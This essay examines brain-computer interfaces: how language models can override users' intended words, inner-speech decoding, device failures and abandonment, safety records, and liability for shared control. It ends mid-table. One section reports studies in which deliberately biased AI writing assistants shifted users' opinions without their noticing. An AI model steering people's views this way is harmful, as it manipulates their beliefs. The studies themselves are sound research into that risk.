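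Suppose a woman who keeps a goat tries to ask "Where is my goat?" The speaker makes the sounds *g* and *k* with the tongue in the same place, and Willett and colleagues found that their decoder was more likely to confuse sounds that people make in similar ways. The signals favour "goat" over "coat" by 3 to 1. The language model has learned from text in which people lose coats much more often than goats, and it favours "coat" by 50 to 1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so w becomes an exponent:

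odds for "coat" = 50^w ÷ 3

At w = 1, the odds in favor of "coat" are 50 ÷ 3, or about 17 to 1, so the BCI outputs the question about her coat. At w = 0.25, the model's odds for "coat" shrink to about 2.7 to 1, slightly weaker than the signals' 3 to 1 for "goat", so the BCI outputs the sentence with "goat". The two sentences tie at a weight of about 0.28.

A low weight can lead to more errors, though. Suppose the signals favour the right word three times out of four, always by 3 to 1, and the woman mentions her coat 50 times as often as her goat. At w = 1, the BCI always produces "coat" and is wrong once in 51 sentences, or 2% of the time. At w = 0.25, it always follows the signals and is wrong 25% of the time. An engineer who wanted the fewest errors would choose w = 1, even though the woman could then never ask about her goat.

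A language model's prior odds come mostly from strangers' writing, whereas the copilot's odds in the two-cup example came from the user's own habits. If this woman mentions her goat as often as her coat, w = 1 gives her the wrong word half the time, and the lower weight does better on every measure. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a language model can dominate the neural evidence when a decoder aims at high-level targets such as meanings. The problem is worse for a word missing from the model's vocabulary, because its probability is zero and no signal, however clear, can produce it.

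### How much of the accuracy comes from the language model

The language model seems to have corrected a large share of Bennett's words that contained phoneme errors. Before the model was applied, 19.7% of her phonemes were wrong. If those errors were independent, about 48% of three-phoneme words would contain at least one (1 − 0.803³). That estimate is likely too high, because errors probably come in clusters. In the finished sentences, 23.8% of words were wrong.

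Willett and colleagues also ran a better language model on the same recordings of Bennett's signals, and the word error rate fell to 17.4%. When she was limited to 50 words, far fewer words were wrong, although phoneme errors were slightly more common than before, at 21.4%. Willett and colleagues point out that the raw phonemes often made sense on their own, and conclude that good performance doesn't depend too heavily on the language model. That seems right about where the content came from, since no model could have guessed her sentences without the signals. But the word error rate that people quote depends on both the signals and the language model.

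*A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that reached 78 words a minute, with a much smaller vocabulary of 1,024 words. The clearest measurement of how much a language model contributes comes from Mandarin. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* compares sentences decoded with and without a language model based on three-word sequences. The model raised the share of correct characters from 61.5% to 73.1% but slowed communication from 56.7 to 49.7 characters a minute. Both accuracy figures have large uncertainty, so a longer test could easily show a different gain.

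The big improvement in accuracy came with Casey Harrell. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) report in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* that 2.5% of his words were wrong at 31.6 words a minute, with the 125,000-word vocabulary. They put the error rate of smartphone dictation at about 5%. One language model turned his phonemes into words, and two more picked the most likely sentence. Card and colleagues credit a better language model with part of the improvement, but Harrell also had twice as many electrodes in the relevant area as Bennett, and he spoke more slowly than she did and more slowly than he later did in daily life.

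Harrell has also used a system with no language model, described in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar, Card and colleagues, 2025). It turned the activity from his 256 electrodes directly into sound with a delay of about 10 milliseconds, so he heard himself as he spoke. Wairagkar and colleagues write in their dataset notes that he changed his intonation and sang short melodies, and Naddaf (2025) reports that he could stress different words in the same sentence. The system had no word list either, and he could say "um" and words that don't exist, according to *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*.

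This freedom came at a high price in clarity. When listeners wrote down what they heard, they got about 44% of the words wrong.

| System | Speed | Errors | Part played by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 62 words a minute | 23.8% of words | A better model cut errors to 17.4% on the same recordings |
| Metzger and colleagues | 78 words a minute | 25% of words | Vocabulary limited to 1,024 words |
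| Mandarin system | 49.7 characters a minute | 26.9% of characters | Without it, 38.5% of characters were wrong |
| Card and colleagues | 31.6 words a minute | 2.5% of words | Three models in sequence, with no separate figure for their share |
| Wairagkar and colleagues | Sound after about 10 milliseconds | About 44% of words, as heard by listeners | None |

The last two rows describe the same man with the same implant. Reading text is easier than understanding a synthetic voice, so the language models don't account for all of the difference. Still, Harrell has had to choose between a system that gets nearly every word right and one that lets him sound sarcastic.

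All the text results have another weakness as evidence about authorship, meaning whether the words express what the person meant and would endorse. Researchers usually measure errors by having participants copy sentences, and both Bennett and Harrell copied theirs from a collection of ordinary telephone conversations, on which a language model does well. Card and colleagues also checked Harrell's own sentences, and found 3.7% of words wrong in the 925 sentences whose intended wording they could establish. They couldn't establish it for another 264, more than a fifth of the total. If unusual sentences were harder to verify, the check would have missed the cases in which a language model does the most harm.

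### Words the user never meant to say

A speech BCI also must not voice what its user is only thinking. Cheol Jun Cho, who helped lead work on another voice system, told TechSpot that his team decodes what happens "after we've decided what to say". In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) found that the boundary between thinking and deciding to speak is less clear than this suggests.

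Researchers recorded from the motor cortex of four people, including Bennett and Harrell, and found that imagining a word produced a weaker version of the activity seen when they tried to say it. Three of the participants then used a BCI by imagining whole sentences. It got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of them tried. The participants liked imagining sentences because trying to speak is tiring. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech also detected imagined sentences better than chance, so a BCI could in principle say aloud something the user had only thought.

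Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked for. Bennett memorised three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. During the wait, the researchers could partly decode the directions from an area involved in speech, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They couldn't do this when she memorised a single arrow or a drawing of three lines, which she had less reason to put into words. The effect was weaker in a stroke survivor.

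In another test, Harrell and the stroke survivor counted coloured shapes on a crowded grid. The decoded numbers rose as they counted, by 0.48 per position for Harrell and 0.33 for the stroke survivor, where perfect decoding would give 1. An ordinary language model is likely to predict "three" after "one, two", so it might have produced the rise by itself. Kunz and colleagues therefore used a model that scored each number independently of the numbers around it, which left the participants' brain activity as the best explanation for the rise.

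Kunz and colleagues had less success decoding open-ended thought. When they asked Harrell to think of things like a favourite film quote, the decoder produced an average of about 22 words, compared with about six when they asked him to clear his mind. Most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and they chose not to publish it because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what the participants had thought. Besides the danger of mind-reading, there is a danger that a language model can turn weak or accidental signals into a readable phrase, which a listener may attribute to someone who neither said nor thought it.

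The researchers tested two safeguards. For BCIs that decode attempted speech, they also trained the decoder on imagined sentences, labelled as silence. This can work because trying to speak adds a signal that imagining speech doesn't, and that signal was present even in a man who can move only his eyes. In tests on recordings, the decoder stayed quiet during imagined sentences and decoded attempted ones about as well as before, but the researchers haven't yet tried it in live use.

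Users of BCIs that decode inner speech unlock the system by thinking "chittychittybangbang". Bennett tested this live on 80 sentences, half of them with the keyword, and the system responded correctly to 79. After it unlocked, 43% of her words were decoded wrongly, even with a 50-word vocabulary. The test was short, and between keywords she was imagining set sentences. We don't know how often ordinary thinking would unlock the system over a day, or how the system would treat a private thought she had halfway through a sentence she wanted to say.

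Locks like these separate speaking from thinking. They are no help with a sentence that the user did start and the machine finished.

### Writing with suggestions

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and a Neuralink implant, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 about a friend who wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. A chatbot drafted several replies, and Smith picked one that recommended a bouquet of carrots. He found the joke funny and was happy to send it, but the chatbot had come up with it, and his friend probably couldn't have known that.

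Most of the evidence on how this kind of help affects people comes from those who can type. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos, 2020) found that when people captioning photographs were shown word suggestions, they wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. This is the goat problem without noisy signals, since the writers could have typed whatever they liked and the suggestions still drew them towards the expected word.

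Suggestions can also change what people believe. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, though most of them didn't notice the bias. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone, and in a survey afterwards they were more likely to hold its opinion.

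Later work has extended both findings. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, studied 118 people in India and the United States who wrote about subjects such as food and festivals. The AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. They also saved the Indian participants less effort than they saved the Americans, because the suggestions suited the Indian participants less well.

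In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people on political questions such as the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither prevented the shift, which suggests that a label is unlikely to solve the problem.

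The researchers in the two opinion studies deliberately biased their assistants, but a product's bias may be weaker or less consistent. They also measured attitudes soon after the writing, so the shift may fade. Choosing between "goat" and "coat" doesn't promote an opinion, so the results apply most directly to systems like Smith's, which offer whole replies. With these systems, a BCI user may be more easily influenced than a typist, because turning down a suggestion takes a typist a few seconds and could take Smith minutes. Nobody seems to have run these experiments with BCI users.

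### What the remedies cost

Asking the user to confirm each sentence takes much less time than asking about each word. If each confirmation takes two seconds, confirming 20 ten-word sentences takes 40 seconds. Harrell would need a little over six minutes to produce those 200 words at the speed Card and colleagues measured, so confirming each sentence would add about a tenth to his time. He seems to have found this bearable. Card and colleagues let him mark each sentence as right or wrong by looking at a button, and he did so within 30 seconds for 96% of almost 22,700 sentences.

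If the woman had to confirm the model's words, she would catch "coat", because she knows she asked about a goat. Confirmation wouldn't have helped Jakesch's participants, who had accepted the suggestions and by the end often agreed with them.

Ranked alternatives save her from starting again only if the list includes the right sentence. A list ordered by total score could fill up with common sentences, such as "Where is my coat?" and "Where is my boat?" It would be better to reserve one place for the sentence that best matches the signals alone (w = 0), although she would then have to read an extra line that would usually be nonsense.

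A display that highlights doubtful words would miss the error in the goat example, because at w = 1 the BCI gives "coat" a probability of about 94% (50 ÷ 53). The display should instead highlight words where the signals and the language model favor different words. Nagarajan's proposal to slow assistance down when the evidence is unclear has the same problem. A system that checks only its overall confidence wouldn't slow down in this example, because the combined score strongly favors the wrong word.

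Users could also set w themselves, perhaps with a control that runs from "literal" to "fluent". Someone telling a joke or talking about her animals could lower w and accept more garbled words. The control adds no work for users who leave it alone, but few will know that a weight of 1 is causing their trouble with words like "goats", and many will keep the default.

A more convenient option is to train the language model on her own writing, so that "goat" is no longer improbable. The engineers should use only sentences that she has confirmed or corrected. Otherwise the model would learn to repeat its own mistakes, like the copilot that ended up always handing over the right-hand cup. Even then, it would learn what she used to say, and she may have changed her mind since.

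Spelling may be the best way to get a single word right. Card and colleagues let Harrell spell out names and other words that the decoder had missed. In Metzger, Liu and colleagues' *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022), a man with severe paralysis spelled at 29.4 characters a minute. At that speed, "goat" takes about eight seconds, but a 200-word message, at five characters a word, would take 34 minutes.

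### Testing who wrote a sentence

Some fairly simple experiments would help determine who the author is, which error rates can't settle. For communication, Nagarajan would apply her constant-signal test to three versions of the output: the decoder alone, the decoder with completion, and the decoder with completion that accounts for uncertainty. She expects that more help with unclear signals may improve performance, but that users may also correct the meaning more often or feel less like the author. Researchers could run the comparison on sentences a user has already produced and ask the user which version they meant.

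Researchers should also include sentences that the language model considers unlikely and report those results separately, as with the unlikely goals in tests of shared control. Participants can copy these sentences, because the researchers then know the intended words. It would also be useful to feed the system noise, another check from those tests. Any fluent sentence it then produces comes from the language model, and knowing the model's typical phrases would help researchers notice them in a user's conversation.

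For replies like Smith's one about carrots, researchers need to ask whether he endorses them, because he had no intended wording to compare them with. A week later, they could show him a mix of replies he wrote unaided, replies he picked from suggestions, and replies the chatbot drafted but he never saw, and ask which ones express what he would have wanted to say. If he endorsed the unseen replies as readily as the ones he picked, the chatbot would be imitating him well, and his approval of a reply would be weak evidence that he had written any of it.

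## What happens when the device fails, changes or is taken away

If a BCI writes "coat" when its user meant "goat", she can spell the word out, but if it stops working, she may be unable to tell anyone that it has. She also can't replace a broken implant as easily as a handheld device.

A practised user's brain has learned to predict what the decoder will do, so even a change meant to improve the decoder can disrupt movements she no longer has to think about. She has built habits around the device, and so have the people near her, who may have stopped checking on her every hour. She may also have become worse at using whatever she relied on before, because she has stopped practising or her illness has progressed.

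### The threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain

Arbaugh received his Neuralink implant in January 2024. Its 1,024 electrodes sit on fine threads that a robot sewed into his motor cortex, and within weeks a number of them had pulled out. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* puts the loss at around 870 electrodes, leaving about 150 working. His best daily cursor speed fell from about 8 bits per second to 2, according to a chart in Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024).

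He asked whether surgeons could remove, repair or replace the implant. Neuralink's medical team preferred to avoid another brain operation, and its engineers changed the software. They made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons and improved both the user interface and the translation of signals into cursor movements. His best speed climbed back to about 8.

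The one-line decoder *y* = *Du* helps explain how this could work. When an electrode fails, the weights in its column of *D* multiply noise. Engineers can refit *D* so that those weights fall close to zero and the decoder relies more on the surviving channels. Neuralink's software is more complicated, but a cursor still needs only two velocities, which 150 channels can be enough to supply. They might not be enough for speech or for a hand with many joints.

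The recovery was valuable to Arbaugh, but the chart can't show which changes produced it or how much his own practice contributed. It also gives only each day's best result, so it shows little about how the cursor worked when he was tired. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* reports that the company apparently disclosed the problem only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, though people deciding whether to volunteer needed to know sooner. During the second participant's operation, surgeons reduced the brain's movement and the gap beneath the implant, and Neuralink's next *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no retraction.

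### When the maker stops supporting a device

Arbaugh had the support of a company with engineers to spare, but users of the Argus II, a retinal implant made by the Californian company Second Sight, lost that kind of support. More than 350 blind people had the implant, which gave them a crude sense of light and dark, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. Second Sight began phasing it out in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Sandberg's *Your eyes will be discontinued* explains that users then couldn't get upgrades or replace broken devices.

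Barbara Campbell had had the implant for four years when it failed in a New York subway station, Science Friday reports, citing an investigation by IEEE Spectrum. She was changing trains and about to go down some stairs when she heard a few beeps and the patches of light and dark vanished. Any electronic device can fail like this, but once its maker has gone, a user may find nobody with the parts or software to repair it.

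An article reposted by The Living Library lists similar cases among makers of spinal-cord stimulators for chronic pain. Nuvectra, whose device at least 3,000 people had received, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and Stimwave followed in 2022. *Abandoned* (2022), by the journalist Liam Drew, describes how Markus Möllmann-Bohle kept his headache implant working after its maker collapsed. He is an electrical engineer and repaired the external equipment himself, which few patients could do.

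*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) describes how Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost an implant that was working well. She received the experimental device from the Seattle company NeuroVista in November 2010. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a system trained on perhaps half a dozen of her own seizures looked for the patterns that preceded them. When it found these patterns, a handheld unit showed a red light about 15 minutes ahead, giving her time to take medication, and she stopped having seizures. The device was this effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial.

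NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013. Surgeons removed Leggett's implant because no company was left to deal with a flat battery, a broken lead or an infection. Six years later, she cried as she told Kenneally, "I miss my device."

Gilbert, a philosopher, had by then interviewed her and five other users. In Gilbert, Cook and colleagues' *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), one of the six says that the device "became me". *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on six years of interviews with one participant and reports that she suffered lasting trauma after the removal. It argues that she had gained new capacities with the device and that the removal deprived her of them. Kenneally's account is milder, and describes Leggett as grateful to the staff, who had let her keep the implant as long as they could.

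Leggett had good reason to grieve even if the device was never part of her. She had once broken her jaw in a seizure, and nothing replaced the warnings that had let her prevent seizures. Finding out whether she had lost more than the warnings would have required giving her equally good warnings from a different device and seeing whether her sense of loss lifted. Another participant, Hannah Galvin, was enormously relieved when her implant came out. It had made her depressed by correctly warning her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day.

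### What people can still do without help

Leggett couldn't predict her seizures before she had the implant, so she had no skill of her own to lose. A stroke patient who practises reaching with a robot does have one. In *Review of Control Strategies for Robotic Movement Training After Neurologic Injury* (2009), Laura Marchal-Crespo and David Reinkensmeyer warn that patients may try less hard if a robot will finish the movement for them, which they call slacking. They describe a common rule for setting the robot's help after each attempt, which in simplified form is

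new help = *f* × old help + *g* × error

The error is how far the patient missed the target, *g* sets how strongly the robot reacts to the error, and *f* is the fraction of its previous help that the robot keeps. If *f* is 1, the help never fades. Once the help is large enough to bring the error to zero, it stays at that level, and the patient can stop trying. If *f* is 0.9, the robot drops a tenth of its help after every attempt. If *g* is 0.5, the patient would then have to miss by 0.2 each time to keep one unit of help, because 0.5 × 0.2 makes up for the 0.1 that fades. A patient who wants to hit the target therefore has to do more of the work.

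Later trials partly support the worry. George Hornby and colleagues (2008) trained 48 people who could walk after a stroke, and those helped by a therapist gained more walking speed than those whose legs were guided by a robot. In the much larger RATULS trial (2019), Helen Rodgers and colleagues found that robot training improved stroke patients' arm function no more than usual care did. Neither trial showed that a robot took away an ability someone already had, and RATULS didn't test whether slacking explained its result.

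Studies of AI have also mostly measured how well people learn something new. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone sat unaided. Giving hints instead of answers removed most of this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

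Both tests came soon after the practice, so we can't tell from them whether the AI users would have caught up. The colonoscopy study comes closer to measuring the loss of an established skill, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

Struggling on the first day without a device is also weak evidence of lasting loss, because the brain's forward model takes time to readjust. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi had people reach for targets while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hands off course. People learned to cancel the push, and when it stopped, their hands swerved the other way until they readjusted. The brain changes that Kieliba and Makin found after people trained with an extra thumb also seemed to fade within about a week in those they scanned again.

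Researchers looking for a lasting loss of skill should test people before they get the device, on the day they stop using it, and again after some weeks of practice without it. If the people tested have ALS, researchers would also have to allow for the disease, which can take away a skill whether or not the person had help.

Losing an unaided skill often does no harm. Arbaugh may have become clumsier with his old mouth stick, but this hardly matters while the implant works, and he could relearn the stick if he had to. The loss matters more for a stroke patient who is going home without the robot, or for a user who needs the skill to notice the device's mistakes, as pilots do.

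### Updates and intruders

The engineers who restored Arbaugh's cursor could also have made it worse, because a maker can change a decoder without another operation and, if the system allows it, from a distance. Suppose a company updates the decoders of 30 people. The cursor becomes 10% faster for 27 of them and 50% slower for the other three. The average change is

(27 × 10% − 3 × 50%) ÷ 30 = +4%

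The company could truthfully announce an improvement, and the three people would have to complain through the decoder that the update had spoiled.

Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys regained control once the researchers undid their changes to the decoder, which is a good reason for makers to keep the previous version available and let users switch back. Brain signals drift, so an old version will not work indefinitely, and a user should try a new one while the old one still works. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) also recommends that trials record when each participant used each version. Without those dates, investigators could blame the wrong version for a problem that began after an update.

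If an implant accepts wireless commands, an intruder could in principle read private data, stop the device or change what it does. The danger is greater if the implant can stimulate the brain. No attack on a patient through a BCI appears to be on public record.

Makers of other implants have already had to fix security flaws. In 2017 the FDA announced a security update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, though it knew of no patient harmed by a hacker. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a simple backup mode at 67 beats a minute. In earlier updates about 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely, a rate that would mean about 14 failures if every patient had the update. Doctors and patients had to weigh that small, known risk against the possibility of an attack.

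### What is known about long-term harm

The largest safety record that Xing and colleagues review comes from BrainGate, whose electrodes connect to a computer through the skin. Between 2004 and 2021, 14 people had these implants for a combined 12,203 days. Investigators attributed 68 adverse events to the device, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were irritation or other skin changes near the incision or the connector. No device-related infection inside the skull or in deep tissue led to a hospital stay, intravenous antibiotics or removal of the implant.

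In an Australian study of the Stentrode, four people had eight mild device effects over 12 months. Dividing the days by the events gives almost the same rate for both implants:

BrainGate: 12,203 ÷ 68 ≈ one event every 179 days

Stentrode: 4 × 365 ÷ 8 ≈ one event every 183 days

This comparison is close to meaningless. Four of the Stentrode events were bruises from the surgical cut, so its rate would probably have fallen if the study had run longer. BrainGate's connector, by contrast, can irritate the skin for as long as it is in place. The two trials also defined events differently, and a count of events doesn't show whether they happened to many people or mostly to one.

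Good results are also hard to interpret when a study has few participants. None of the four Stentrode users had a blocked vein after a year. But even if half of all users developed one within a year, a group of four would have no cases one time in 16.

Doctors can't see some kinds of damage while an implant is in use. One study of 980 electrodes, removed from three people after roughly two and a half to six years, found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips that didn't always show in the electrical measurements. The evidence on stimulation is more encouraging. Over 2 to 10 years, five people received more than 170 million pulses in total. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the pulses stopped, usually for less than 10 seconds, and none was painful. But the sessions were monitored and had strict limits, so they don't show that stimulation all day at home would be safe.

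Researchers don't agree on how many people have had implants. Xing and colleagues cite one review that counted 67 participants and another that counted 214. The counts differ because the reviews included different kinds of study. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025) found 80 people in 112 studies, only 17.9% of which measured clinical outcomes. Several papers may also describe the same person. Xing and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say which type of implant is safest. They propose a common record for every trial but acknowledge that no one has tested whether it would improve care.

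### Preparing for failure

Designers have to decide in advance what a device should do when it loses the signal, and the safe choice depends on the task. A cursor can just stop. A robotic arm holding hot tea should keep its grip. Cutting the power to an exoskeleton could make its wearer fall, so its joints should lock or lower her slowly. A speech BCI should play a message about the fault, because listeners might otherwise mistake the user's silence for an answer.

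The user also needs a way to act without the device. Xing and colleagues want doctors to test this fallback before the operation. It can be much slower than the implant. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, averaged about 56 words a minute with his implant at home, but Card and colleagues measured only about six with a head-controlled mouse. At those speeds, a 200-word message would take him less than four minutes with the implant and more than half an hour with the mouse. The mouse is still far better than having no way to write, but ALS can take away head movement too, so users and carers should keep testing the fallback after the operation.

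A woman with ALS in Utrecht used a fully implanted BCI at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. She used it less after about the sixth year and stopped seven and a half years after the operation, when she could no longer control it reliably. The researchers, Mariska Vansteensel and colleagues, found no technical fault and suspected that the disease had damaged her brain, so a new implant might not have helped her. People in her position may need carers who check on them at fixed times rather than waiting to be called.

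Long-term support also costs money that a trial may not have set aside. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) warns that insurers can refuse to pay for the upkeep of an experimental device even when it works. According to *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (2025), some participants have been ready to take out a second mortgage to keep their devices. A company could set money aside before the first operation. It could also deposit its designs and software with a third party, who would release them if the company failed so that users could at least pay someone else for repairs.

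Some people will want their implant removed. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch research ethics committees, describes one committee that asked researchers to tell BCI participants clearly that the device would be removed at the end of the trial. The committee also asked for continued access afterwards, free of charge and according to the participant's wishes. The promise of removal would have been enough for Galvin, but Leggett would have needed continued access, which she could hardly have known in 2010, before she had used the device. Researchers should therefore ask participants again during the trial what they want, while there is still time to arrange it.

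## Who answers for a joint action, and what the law says

A robotic arm can also injure someone who never agreed to the risk. In the example of the two cups, the decoder correctly read the user's command to go left, but the copilot predicted the wrong target and, because it had 60% of the control, moved the arm towards the full cup on the right. Suppose the arm knocks that cup over and its contents scald a visitor's hand. The visitor will want someone to pay for his treatment and may want to know who was to blame.

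*Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* raises the same problem and asks whether the AI's designer should answer for such an injury. It adds that BCIs are harder to judge than self-driving cars, because they depend on the user's deliberate brain activity.

### The user chose the device

One answer is that the user is responsible because she chose to use the arm. The literature review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that some ethicists compare her to a driver, a parent or a dog owner, who may have to answer for harm they didn't intend. In a survey the review cites, most BCI researchers agreed that users are responsible for what they do through the device.

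Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues' *Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (2018) applies mainly European legal principles and reaches a similar conclusion. According to a summary by INTERFACES, the research project behind the paper, users will usually be responsible for a harmful movement even if a computer controlled it. Using a machine that can foreseeably behave in unpredictable ways is enough for negligence. For civil claims, the paper favours strict liability, under which the user pays even if she was careful.

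The best reply is that she had much less choice than a dog owner. She may have no other way to pick up a cup, while people with working arms can do it without accepting liability for a company's software. Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues accept some of this, since they suggest reconsidering negligence liability for BCIs that restore lost abilities.

Her choice also carries less weight if nobody explained the risk. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of devices that measure a patient's state and adjust their own output. Only one study had a dedicated ethics assessment, and only five looked at how patients decided to take part or whether they could consent. Most of the devices were stimulators for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or tremor, so the figures may not hold for robotic arms. *From trade-offs to translation*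 adds that consenting once isn't enough when a device keeps adapting, because the user may end up with an assistance policy she never agreed to.

Criminal law has a further difficulty, because it traditionally defines an action as a willed bodily movement, and a paralysed user's body doesn't move. *When Thinking is Doing*, by Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, proposes broadening the definition and treating most BCI actions like any others. Someone who deliberately hit a visitor with a robotic arm could then not escape punishment just because their own body hadn't moved. But the broader definition wouldn't make the scald the user's action, since she was trying to move the arm the other way.

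### Whether she could have stopped it

People who hold the user responsible can also say that she had a veto. But the copilot had too much control over the arm for her to steer it back, so she would have needed a separate way to stop it, such as a jaw clench.

She would also have needed time. Suppose she takes 0.3 seconds to notice the mistake, the system takes 0.4 seconds to register her clench, and the arm needs another 0.1 seconds to stop. If the arm is moving at half a metre per second, it can travel up to

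0.5 metres per second × 0.8 seconds = 0.4 metres

If the cup is only 20 centimetres away, the arm hits it after 0.4 seconds, before the system has registered her clench. For her veto to work, the arm would have to move no faster than

0.2 metres ÷ 0.8 seconds = 0.25 metres per second

The user doesn't normally set that limit. Her power to veto is therefore a reason to hold her responsible only if the maker has given her enough warning and made the arm slow enough for her to stop it. If a light had shown the copilot's choice for three seconds and she had ignored it, the visitor would have a much better case against her.

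Users of some devices have even less chance to object. Haag and colleagues found three studies in which patients didn't notice the system at all, though in three others patients could tell whether it was on. A patient may be glad not to notice a stimulator that prevents seizures, but then she can't veto what it does.

### The maker set the assistance policy

The maker decided how much control the copilot would have, how heavily it would weigh the user's habits, and how fast the arm could move near people. On this view, the scald resulted from a flaw in the product. *From trade-offs to translation* would spread liability among manufacturers, developers and clinicians, and *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks* considers the responsibility of the surgeon who implanted a device and the neurologist who programmed it. The surgeon has a good defence here because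 the electrodes and decoder worked, but a clinician who had raised the copilot's share of control against the maker's instructions would not have one.

The maker can reply that a wrong guess doesn't prove a defect. Taking the user's habits into account made the copilot more accurate overall, and no copilot will always guess correctly. This is a good defence of the guess, but a weaker defence of the arm's speed. If the arm could have moved slowly near hot drinks without much inconvenience to the user, the maker could have prevented the injury without improving the copilot's predictions.

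The maker chose to let the copilot keep learning the user's habits after the sale, and could have limited how far those habits could outweigh her signals. This weakens another defence the maker might also raise, that the copilot learned the habits in her own kitchen, where no engineer could check them.

### Nobody fully answers

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what a machine will do, he thought, neither has enough control over it to be fairly held responsible. In this case, the user commanded the opposite movement, the engineers had never seen the visitor, and the copilot can't pay damages or learn from being blamed.

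But people can be responsible for an accident without having predicted its details. The maker knew that the copilot would sometimes pick the wrong object and that people keep hot drinks on tables. *What will this do to me and my brain?* cites several authors who think existing liability rules can deal with BCIs, even though the user and the machine share control.

The visitor's medical bills are the easiest part to settle, because the law can decide in advance who pays. If 1,000 arms cause one £50,000 injury a year, insurance would cost £50 per arm each year before expenses, and the maker could include that in the price. This would be much fairer than leaving one disabled person with the whole bill.

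Insurance doesn't determine who is to blame. If the maker tested the arm well and the user followed the instructions, perhaps nobody is, as with many accidents at home. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid blame by failing to record what its machine did.

### Records a court could use

Without records of what a BCI did, each side can give an account that suits it. *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology* describes a hypothetical driver who says he can't be fully responsible for a crash because his BCI was influencing his brain. A court could test that claim only if it knew what the device had done.

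For the scald, the log should contain the decoded command, the copilot's estimate of the goal, its share of control and the command that reached the arm, all timed by the same clock. Investigators could then recalculate the first moments of the movement:

| Who controls the arm | Command | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| User and copilot, as happened | +0.4 | Right, towards the full cup |
| User alone | −0.5 | Left, away from it |
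| Copilot alone | +1.0 | Right, at full speed |

This would be strong evidence that the injury wouldn't have happened without the copilot. A replay usually has the weakness of leaving out the user's reactions, but that matters less in the first quarter of a second, when she had no time to react. The method therefore works best for injuries that happen so quickly that a veto is unlikely to prevent them.

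If the log instead showed a decoded command of +0.5, investigators would have to find out whether she had meant to go right or the decoder had misread her brain signals. They would need the raw signals from before the arm moved, since later activity may reflect the movement she saw or felt. They would also need the camera images, the software version, and records of any attempts to stop the arm and of who had changed the settings.

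*From trade-offs to translation* says that users and clinicians must be able to audit adaptive systems and intervene in them. Haag and colleagues want regulators such as the FDA to require standard templates for ethical documentation. Neither proposal specifies a log for investigating injuries. A log that stored brain signals permanently would be a privacy risk, especially since some signals may contain inner speech. The device could instead overwrite its raw recordings every few minutes unless someone reported an accident. The user should be able to get a copy of the log without the maker's permission, because the two may be opponents in court.

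### The law in late 2026

Most of the new rules protect privacy or safety, and few would help the visitor's lawyer.

| Law or guidance | Status | Main subject | Does it address the machine's share in an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
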